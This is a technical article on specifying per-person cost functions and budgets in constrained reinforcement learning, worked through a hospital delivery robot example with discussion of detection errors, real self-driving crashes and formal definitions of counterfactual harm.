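# Specifying and learning per-person cost functions for constrained reinforcement learning agents

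## What a per-person cost function does in a constrained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep one or more costs below set limits. These costs usually measure things like collisions, energy use or excess speed, but they can also measure harm to particular people, with a separate cost and limit for each person the agent's behaviour can hurt. A per-person cost function takes an action and the situation in which the agent took it, and returns a number for the harm to one person.

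At each step, the world is in some state s, which for a delivery robot might include its position, its battery charge and who is in the corridor. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The same policy can produce different runs, so designers judge it by its expected total reward, which is the average over runs. They often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is reduced to about 37 per cent of its original value. The expected discounted total is J_r(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where E is the average over runs.

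A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs to this model. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Each person i has a cost function c_i(s, a) and a budget d_i, the limit on the expected total cost that the agent may impose on that person. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every person i,

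where J_i(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c_i(s_t, a_t)] is the person's own expected discounted total.

The usual reference for CMDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. In this literature, the index i normally numbers the constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows this convention, giving each constraint one cost and one threshold without saying whom the cost falls on. A designer can choose to let i stand for a person, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

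Engineers already build similar systems. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, give each user of a simulated mobile network a separate budget for handovers, which are switches between base stations that can interrupt service. Kent and Chernova (2020), in *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation*, plan the movements of a free-flying camera robot that films an astronaut in a simulated space station. One cost represents collision risk and another represents intrusion, which falls exponentially with the distance between the robot and the astronaut's head. In one scenario, the robot may accumulate up to 1 unit of collision cost and 20 of intrusion cost over a three-minute task. Both costs concern the same astronaut, so a second astronaut would require two more cost functions and two more budgets.

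### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines to a ward and can take a short route or a long one. Three people may be in its way: a nurse, a patient with a walking frame and a visitor. The costs below are expected totals for one delivery in some common unit of harm, and defining that unit is a separate problem.

| | Reward | Cost to nurse | Cost to patient | Cost to visitor | Sum of costs |
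|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Long route | 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Budget | | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Always taking the short route exceeds the patient's budget, while always taking the long route stays within all three budgets but uses less than half of each. If the robot instead takes the short route with probability p, the patient's expected cost is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), which stays within 0.5 as long as p is at most 4/7. The expected reward is 7 + 3p, which increases with p, so the best policy takes the short route 4/7 of the time, for an expected reward of about 8.71. The nurse and the visitor each have an expected cost of about 0.79, far below their limit of 2.

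It is normal for the best policy in a CMDP to involve a weighted coin. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, restate Altman's theorem that, with finitely many states and actions and K constraints, some optimal policy needs at most K randomisations. They add that the policy remains optimal after deleting any constraint that does not bind. Only the patient's budget binds here, so one constraint remains and the policy randomises once, where the routes part. Small changes to that budget alter only the coin's odds. For any patient's budget d between 0.1 and 0.8, the robot's share of short trips is (d − 0.1)/0.7, so raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share from 4/7 to 5/7 and the reward from 8.71 to 9.14.

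Adding up the costs and replacing the three budgets with their sum, 4.5, would not enforce the patient's own limit. The short route costs 2.8 in total, so the robot could take it every time and earn 10. The patient's cost would then be 0.8, which is 60 per cent above the original limit, and the allowance that the nurse and the visitor had not used would cover the excess. Tightening the summed budget to about 2.07 restores the 4/7 mix, but finding that figure requires the per-person costs. Even the tightened budget would allow a third route that cost the patient 1.6 and the other two people 0.2 each.

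Separate budgets give separate control in practice, at least over kinds of cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports tests on simulated driving tasks in which a single trained policy accepts different budgets for different kinds of unsafe behaviour, with no direct limit on the total. Relaxing only the hazard budget raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and relaxing only the budget for the speed of disturbed vases raised that cost from 1.67 to 5.16.

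*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that share one budget. In one example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, and a shared limit on collisions rules out a crash but doesn't determine which robot waits. The paper proves, for a class of well-behaved games, that the division of the burden can change while the shared cost stays exactly at its budget. The burden here is reward that the agents give up, not injury to bystanders, so the result is only an analogy, but in both cases the total doesn't show how the burden is distributed.

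### The Lagrangian form

For a small problem a computer can find the best policy exactly by linear programming. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and all the expected costs are linear in them. Learning algorithms for larger problems mostly take another path and fold the costs into the reward, replacing r with

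r(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s, a).

The non-negative weight λ_i is person i's Lagrange multiplier. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise this new reward. After each batch of runs, the algorithm subtracts the budget from person i's estimated cost and adds a small multiple of the difference to λ_i, setting λ_i to zero if it would become negative. The penalty for harming a person therefore rises when their estimated cost is over budget and falls when it is under.

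For the hospital robot, the multipliers of the nurse and the visitor fall to zero. With the patient's multiplier at λ, the short route has a penalized reward of 10 − 0.8λ and the long route 7 − 0.1λ. The two are equal when λ = 3/0.7, or about 4.29. This λ is also the rate at which reward rises with the patient's budget near the optimum, so each extra 0.1 of budget adds about 0.43 of reward.

With a weight below 4.29 the robot does best to take the short route every time, and with a weight above 4.29 the long route every time. At exactly 4.29 every mixture of the two ties, so no fixed weight singles out the 4/7 mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third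 region. There, the right policy is optimal only under weights that make every policy optimal. The right multipliers give the value of the best achievable reward (8.71 for the robot), but not necessarily the policy that achieves it.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training, while the agent works, and to let the policy depend on their current values. If the robot did this and each delivery cost exactly its route's average, a short trip would raise the patient's multiplier by 0.3 steps and a long trip would lower it by 0.4. These changes balance when four trips in seven are short. Without these updates, a learner may find only a cruder policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated factory with a carbon budget, where the exact solution randomises between dirty and clean energy at one state, but a Lagrangian learner found only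 a deterministic approximation. That approximation met the budget and cut the cost from about 99 to 28, but the return fell from about 258 to 178.

One could instead choose the weights by hand, without budgets. Kent and Chernova compared the two approaches on their camera robot and found similar rewards and costs. Budgets were much easier to set, because a budget of 20 means a total cost of 20, whereas the effect of a weight depends on the task and surroundings and has to be found through trial runs. However, their exact method for the budgeted problem took a median of 237 seconds, compared with about one second for fixed weights.

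### Hard and soft limits

The patient's budget of 0.5 limits only the average cost. On four deliveries in seven, the robot takes a route whose expected cost to the patient is 0.8. The CMDP treats a small nuisance on every one of those trips the same as a one-in-ten chance of something ten times as bad, because both have the same expected cost.

A policy's average cost can hide runs with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. The paper also reports tests of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, in which the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These figures overstate how much averaging hides, because the mean was also over budget in eight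 of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task. In the ninth, the mean cost was 19, within budget, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

Liu and colleagues call a limit hard when the budget equals the lowest cost that any run can have, which is usually zero, and soft when the budget is higher. Costs are never negative, so when the expected total is zero, good runs cannot offset a bad one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that soft limits suit matters like wear or battery use, but that robots working near people need hard limits because a positive threshold permits some harm by design. This argument is persuasive for grave injuries but less so for being startled or having to step aside. A zero budget is also useful only if some policy can meet it. The hospital robot could meet one only by staying in the pharmacy, since even the long route costs the patient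 0.1. Wagner and colleagues also report that, with zero budgets, existing methods tend to end up either unsafe or nearly useless at the task.

Designers have options between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety limit. Some bound an expected cost, while others must hold with probability one, over a whole run or at every step. The stricter kind usually gives more safety and less reward. If the hospital robot's costs were the same on every trip, limiting the patient's cost to 0.5 on every delivery would rule out the short route entirely and reduce the reward from 8.71 to 7. Jeong and colleagues use the stricter kind, so no user may exceed the handover budget on any run. The learned penalties cannot guarantee this, so at deployment their system also blocks any action that would exceed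 a budget.

A constraint can also cap the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is never greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so holding expected visits to 0.01 keeps it at or below 1 per cent. A low probability does not guarantee a low expected count, because a rare run can include many visits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost function can enforce a limit on probability, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

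Papers use the terms "hard constraint" and "soft constraint" differently. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), a constraint is hard if the learner satisfies it in every round with high probability, and soft if the total violation during learning only has to stay small relative to the number of rounds.

### Where the costs come from

These calculations all took the numbers 0.8 and 0.1 as given, and neither the linear programme nor the multiplier update checks whether they are right. If someone had entered 0.4 for the patient on the short route, the same steps would have sent the robot that way every time, and every budget would have appeared to be met. Research on solvers rarely faces this problem because its test environments have built-in costs, whereas a hospital corridor provides no cost signal for the patient. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, supplies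 costs for touching hazards, exceeding a speed, rising too high, putting the wrong limb on the ground and leaving a permitted area.

A per-person cost function can come from three main sources. A designer can write it by hand, a model can learn it from people's labels and comparisons of behaviour, or an algorithm can infer it from demonstrations by people or systems that already act within the limits, which is the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). Whichever source the designer uses, the list of people may omit someone the robot can hurt, leaving that person without a cost function, or the function for a person on the list may give the wrong cost.

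## Deciding who is affected

The hospital robot has three cost functions because its designer listed three people, and the solver cannot detect that someone is missing. The designer must therefore decide how people get onto the list and what happens when the number of people changes.

### Lists, detectors and classes

With a fixed list, the designer names everyone before training and supplies a cost function for each person. This works for Kent and Chernova's space station, which has one astronaut, or for a home with known residents. When someone on the list is away, their function returns zero and their budget goes unused. A newcomer has no function until the designer adds one and retrains the agent.

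A robot in a public building needs a perception system to find people in data from cameras or lidar (laser distance sensors). The designer can't write a separate cost function in advance for each stranger, so they write one template, c(s, a, x), where x describes a person's position, speed and perhaps walking aid. Person i's cost function is then c_i(s, a) = c(s, a, x_i).

The template works for any number of people, but a CMDP has a fixed number of constraints. A designer can reserve, say, 20 slots, include their occupants in the state and assign zero cost to empty slots, but a twenty-first person then gets no constraint. Each slot also has its own cost total and Lagrange multiplier, which have to stay with the same person. If the tracking software loses the patient halfway along the short route and then adds them again as someone new, each identity collects 0.4 of the 0.8 cost. Both totals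 are within the limit of 0.5, so the robot takes the short route every time.

Tracking software often splits one person into several identities. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and tested three tracking algorithms on the footage. On one test video with 35 true tracks, the algorithms produced between 407 and 1,543 identities, depending on the combination of detector and tracker. On a second video with 17 true tracks, the best combination produced 34 identities. Some of the extra identities are probably false detections.

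A class such as "pedestrians" can also stand in for individuals, with one function and one budget. The number of constraints then never changes, but the designer has to choose how to combine people's costs:

- **Sum.** Eight people who each bear 0.1 count the same as one person who bears 0.8, so a busy corridor can exhaust the budget when nobody suffers much.
- **Average.** A patient who bears 0.8 among seven unharmed people produces a class cost of only 0.1.
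- **Maximum.** Taking the highest individual cost at each step keeps everyone's total within the class budget. However, eight small harms to eight people at different moments still add up to 0.8.

Members of a class may also differ. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses 8,883 judgements by 135 mobility-aid users, who looked at 50 street images and said whether they could get past. For one obstacle, cane users largely agreed while manual-wheelchair users were split. The judgements concern access rather than harm, but a single cost for "wheelchair users" would hide the same kind of disagreement.

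### Missed, merged and phantom people

With the correct list, the hospital robot takes the short route on 4/7 of its trips. Errors in the list change its behaviour as follows.

| List used | Short trips | Reward | Patient's true cost (budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57% | 8.71 | 0.50 |
| Patient missed | 100% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Patient and visitor merged | 100% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Patient split into two identities | 100% | 10 | 0.80 |
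| Phantom person added | 36% | 8.09 | 0.35 |

If the detector misses the patient, only the nurse's and the visitor's budgets remain. The short route fits within both, so the robot always takes it.

Merging the patient and the visitor into one averaged entry has the same effect. The merged entry has a cost of 0.9 on the short route and a budget of 1.25, the average of 0.5 and 2. Keeping the stricter budget of 0.5 would protect the patient here by limiting the short route to a third of trips, but it would not protect the patient in general. If the visitor bore no cost on either route, the average cost on the short route would be 0.4, and the robot would again take that route every time. Using the higher of the two costs at each step with the lower of the two budgets always protects both people, but here it would send the robot the long way on every trip.

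Merged entries also occur in real data. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of over 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor settings in which a pedestrian pushing someone in a wheelchair forms a single class. A robot that used those classes directly would have one entry for two people with very different exposure to a collision. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives another example of harm from merging, in which a power company's planning agent divides a city into fewer, larger neighbourhoods. When the agent has to cut supply, it leaves some people without power unnecessarily because it cannot make a smaller cut.

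A phantom is an entry for someone who is not there, created, for example, when the detector labels a coat stand as a person. Suppose the phantom's cost is 1.2 on the short route and 0.1 on the long one, with a budget of 0.5. The short-route share p must satisfy 1.2p + 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.5, so it is at most 4/11, or about 36 per cent. If the phantom's cost on the long route were 0.6, neither route would fit the budget and the robot could not deliver.

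Staff will notice a phantom because the robot slows down or stops. Missing a patient raises the reward to 10 and leaves every recorded cost within its budget, so a designer comparing the two systems on those figures would prefer the one that missed the patient.

### Tempe and San Francisco

Two self-driving car accidents show how a person can lose protection after the sensors have detected them. Any planner similarly depends on its list of the people around it, though neither accident is evidence about CMDPs specifically.

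On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
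| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, much as a tracker does when it gives the patient a new identity. It also treated anything classed as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. In effect, it assigned a default cost of zero to an unidentified object beside that path.

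The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Other safeguards failed too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and the system avoided a collision in 17 of them. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

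In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. Cruise acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software mistook this for a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of staying still, and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Cruise.

The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios, in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After she fell, most of her body was outside the lidar's view (Carrier Management, 2024), but a side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. Exponent also found that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them or her (Electrek, 2024).

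She was therefore on the car's list until the moment she was in most danger. A hospital patient who falls beside a robot with a waist-high sensor could disappear from its list in the same way. A safer rule would keep the entry until the sensors find the person somewhere else or confirm that the space around and beneath the robot is empty. The problem is unlikely to show up in ordinary operation, because Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

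### Whom detectors miss

Detectors miss some people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, although only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Better detectors missed fewer children and fewer adults, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' was larger. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26.06 per cent of children and 5.24 per cent of adults. Children's smaller size in the image may explain part of the gap.

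The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors and found average miss rates of 30.15 per cent for light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent for dark-skinned people, which was not a significant difference. Three of the detectors showed significant gaps, all with higher miss rates for light-skinned people. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found lower precision for darker-skinned people, but it covered one dataset and two detectors. Women and men had nearly equal miss rates by day, but at night the rates were 36.57 per cent for women and 33.20 per cent for men.

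Posture and concealment also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. People with their legs together, usually because they were standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 percentage points higher than people with their legs apart or bent. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for part of the head. A patient resting behind a walking frame or a trolley may be harder to detect for both reasons.

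The main recorded problem in detecting mobility aids is confusion between classes. In the car-park videos that Liu and colleagues filmed, the best average precision was 14.0 per cent for cane users, compared with 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs. This score reflects false detections and badly placed outlines as well as misses. Detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without aids, so many cane users would still have an entry, but possibly with the wrong cost. The volunteers were graduate students imitating users of these aids, and real users may move differently.

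All these figures come from single images, and a system that watches someone for several seconds gets more chances to detect them. Tests of whole cars nonetheless show similar gaps. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) reports track tests of three cars in the dark and under artificial light. Two did not slow at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips on its limbs, while the third avoided a collision in all but one run. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, night-time collision avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. High-visibility clothing sometimes led to a complete loss of detection in AAA's tests too.

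A designer can reduce misses by accepting less certain detections. Detectors give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores detections that score below a threshold the designer chooses. For F2DNet, one of the detectors Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, the miss rate was 3.57 per cent with no threshold and 39.50 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. A lower threshold normally lets in more false detections.

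Multiplying each person's cost by the probability that they are real weakens the limit for people who are hard to detect. If the detector gives the patient a probability of 0.6, the short route's cost falls from 0.8 to 0.48, which is within budget. The robot then takes that route every time, and a patient who is really there still bears a cost of 0.8. To protect people equally, the designer has to apply the budget as if each detected person is there and accept losing some reward to false detections.

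### People no detector can list

Some people affected by the robot's actions are outside its detection range when it acts. A visitor may be behind a door that the robot is about to pass, or may slip an hour later on liquid that it spilled. Discounting reduces the weight of later harm, and a model that ends when the robot delivers the medicine excludes any harm after that. The designer can instead count the expected harm at the time of the action. The designer would then assign the cost to a role, such as "the next person through this door", and the robot would not need to detect the person.

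Others are harmed indirectly, as when the robot startles a nurse, who then drops equipment on a patient. Nashed and colleagues observe that most formal definitions of fairness also leave such people out, representing only the people a system makes decisions about. In a parole decision, for instance, these definitions omit the prisoner's dependents.

On the hospital ward, the patient waiting for the medicine is easy to overlook because the robot may never pass near them. Suppose the wait costs this patient 0.2 when the robot takes the short route and 0.6 when it takes the long one. If the patient's budget is 0.5, at least a quarter of trips must be short, which is compatible with the upper limit of 4/7 that protects the patient in the corridor. If the budget is 0.3, at least three-quarters must be short, and no policy can satisfy both patients' limits. Adding a person to the list can therefore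 make the robot less cautious towards others, or show that the budgets conflict.

### When people disagree about who counts

The management paper *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) argues that managers give priority to people they see as having power, a legitimate claim and an urgent claim. A patient with a walking frame may have a legitimate and urgent claim but little power to press it. The theory helps predict whom a designer will overlook, but if designers used it to decide whom to list as affected, people's protection would depend partly on their power.

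The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl discussed a version of it in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, yet the group has to exist before it can decide. The same problem arises for the robot, since a person on the short route suffers nothing if the robot always goes the other way. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For a CMDP, this means listing, before solving the problem, everyone whom some available policy could harm.

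The usual objection is that this would include almost everybody, which Goodin largely accepted. This is a serious problem for voting, because each extra voter dilutes the others' votes. It matters less for budgets, because adding a constraint that does not bind leaves the best policy unchanged. But someone still has to supply the extra cost functions, and if many people have very small budgets, there may be no policy that satisfies them all.

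Having a say in a decision also differs from having one's harm counted, because a decision can harm an unconscious patient who cannot take part in it. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people bound by the decision. It may suit laws, but it is a poor guide to whom a robot should list as affected, because a robot can injure a visitor without having any authority over them.

A dispute over whether someone is affected does not need to be settled if including that person leaves the policy unchanged. The designer can check this by solving the problem with and without the person and comparing the policies. In the hospital example, removing the visitor does not change the policy, but removing the patient changes it completely. The test requires a provisional cost function and budget for the disputed person. It cannot determine whether a porter's loss of work to the robot, for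 example, is the relevant kind of harm.

### A default cost for unidentified people

Since no list will be complete, a designer might rely on a default cost for anyone the robot has not identified. Write this cost as c_0 and its budget as d_0. Suppose c_0 is at least as high as the cost to any person who could be present, and d_0 is no higher than anyone's budget. Then, for every unlisted person i,

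J_i(π) ≤ J_0(π) ≤ d_0 ≤ d_i,

so the robot stays within everyone's budget without detecting them. This is a strong argument for a default, and an incomplete list offers no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the default cost is high enough. Suppose the detector misses the hospital patient, and the default entry has a budget of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 on the long route. Setting its cost on the short route to 0.8 restores the correct policy, but a cost of 0.5 or less stays within the budget and has no effect. In Tempe, the software's treatment of "other" objects amounted to a default that was too low to have an effect.

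A high default also has drawbacks. A default of 2 reduces short trips to about 21 per cent and the reward to 7.63. The patient waiting for medicine then bears a cost of 0.52, which exceeds a budget of 0.5, because the default covers only harm to people near the robot. It therefore cannot replace an entry for someone whom delay would harm. It also misses any harm that the designer has not considered. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians but splashes them by driving fast through puddles.

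The default and the list work best together, with the default applying until the robot has good evidence for a lower cost. That way, a robot that failed to recognise the patient would slow down instead of leaving the patient unprotected.

The main practical threat to this arrangement is false stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road until developers added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. Uber feared false alarms and delayed emergency braking for everyone. A hospital could instead install corridor cameras, so that the robot drops the default only where it can confirm that nobody is there.

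## Defining harm to one person

The short route costs the hospital patient 0.8, but that number means nothing until the designer has chosen a measure of how well off the patient is, a baseline and a unit. The measure might be comfort, or the chance of avoiding a fall. The baseline is the alternative course of events against which the patient counts as worse off, and the unit fixes how large a loss scores 1. If the patient ends up at level u and would have been at level b on the baseline, the usual cost is

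max(0, b − u).

The maximum keeps the cost from going negative, so a robot that leaves the patient better off on one trip cannot use that benefit to offset harm on the next.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a patient is waiting for a painkiller, and their comfort is 0.6 on the ward's scale of 0 to 1 when the robot sets out. The robot takes the long route and arrives late, and an hour later the patient's comfort is 0.5. The cost of that trip depends on the baseline.

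| Baseline | Comfort on the baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier state | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The robot does nothing, so no painkiller arrives | 0.2 | 0 |
| A default action: a porter brings the painkiller promptly | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| An entitlement: the ward's own standard for pain relief | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With a budget of 0.15, the trip is acceptable if the designer compares it with the earlier state or with doing nothing, but it violates the budget if the designer compares it with the porter or the ward's standard.

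The earlier state is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it makes the cost include changes the robot did not cause. If a patient's illness gets worse during the delivery, the cost rises whatever the robot does. This baseline can also miss harm the robot does cause. If the patient would have recovered to 0.9 but the robot's interference holds them at 0.6, the cost is zero.

Comparing with inaction avoids both errors. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues that compared the world either with one in which the agent had done nothing since the start, or with one in which it does nothing at the current step. The comparison at the current step can miss delayed harm. If the robot knocks over a walking frame and the patient falls a minute later, doing nothing at the moment of the fall would not have prevented it.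 The cost must therefore be assigned when the robot knocks over the frame, so u must include the patient's prospects as well as their present condition.

Inaction is also a poor baseline for people who depend on the agent. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a case in which Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, she has only failed to benefit him, but if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, she has harmed him by the same inaction. Her obligation changes the default action, and therefore the baseline. Likewise, once a hospital has replaced its porters with robots, a robot that stays in the pharmacy can harm the patients waiting upstairs.

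### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison with a default action into a formula. The harm an action does to a person is

E[max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)],

where utility is a number for how well off the person is. The expectation covers what would have happened to the same person under the default action, given what did happen to them.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients recover. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated, patients divide as follows.

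| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% |
| Recovers only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Dies only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% |

With a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both treatments, which is the rise in the recovery rate, and Richens and colleagues prove that this identity always holds. Averaging before taking the maximum would miss the harm from treatment 2, because max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) is zero for both treatments.

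In a CMDP, a budget of 0.05 on this harm would let the agent use treatment 2 on at most half of patients. A budget of zero would rule out treatment 2 without increasing deaths, as long as treatment 1 is available.

Richens and colleagues also give a version for sequential decisions, which subtracts λ times the harm from the reward at each step, with λ fixed in advance. A designer can use the same quantity as a per-person cost by comparing person i's own utility, u_i, in the next state:

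c_i(s, a) = E[max(0, u_i(next state under the default action) − u_i(next state under a))].

The solver then adjusts λ_i to fit the budget. Accepting slightly less benefit can avoid much of this harm. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by 2 per cent.

The formula gives a strange answer when something else would have caused the same injury. If the robot knocks down a patient whom a runaway trolley would have hit a second later, the patient is no worse off than on the baseline, so the harm is zero. For such cases, Richens and colleagues use a path-specific version, which ignores the action's effect on the other cause. Here it would leave the trolley out of the baseline and count the fall as harm by the robot. But it would also attribute harm to a robot that nudged the patient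 out of the trolley's way, so the designer has to decide which version to use in each situation.

### A default level instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm from a default utility d, a level the person can reasonably expect. In the simplest case, if an action caused an outcome with utility u, and another available action would have led to u′, the harm is

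max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

taking the alternative that makes this largest. The agent answers for the shortfall from d, but only as far as it could have done better. In one of their examples a waiter can expect a 20 per cent tip on a $100 bill, but the customer has only $5. Leaving $5 does no harm, and leaving $1 does.

They set d at full recovery and count every death the doctor's choice caused, which gives different figures for the two treatments. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so it harms 20 per cent of patients, including those the disease would have killed. Of the 20 per cent who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent.

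The critics mainly object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. If the aim were only to minimise harm, refusing all treatment would be better than treatment 2, even though treatment 2 saves 30 more patients in every 100. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that treatment 1 is the right default for a doctor whose guidelines require it. The critics also object to the 16 per cent figure because it compares the treatment each patient received with the one that would have been best for that patient, which the doctor had no way of knowing.

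Choosing a default level takes at least as much judgement as choosing a default action, because the level can change which option is less harmful. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication, with a certain utility of 0.5, or have surgery, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the patient dies. Suppose the surgery kills one patient in ten. If the default level d is 1, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. If the patient has grown used to life on medication and d is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.05.

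For a per-person cost function, the choice may depend mainly on what the designer can compute. A default action suits a hospital with an established way of making deliveries that a simulator can imitate, while a default level suits one with a published standard of care. Beckers and colleagues' full definition requires a search over alternative actions and causes, which becomes intractable as the number of variables grows, although they expect most practical cases to be small. Leaving out the causal test gives max(0, d − u), which needs only the actual outcome. This value is never lower than their measure, but it penalizes the robot for shortfalls that it could not have prevented.

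### Harm that nobody can observe

Each patient either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call a similar approach to medical decisions, proposed by Judea Pearl and others, "dangerously misguided", partly because it depends on outcomes that cannot be observed.

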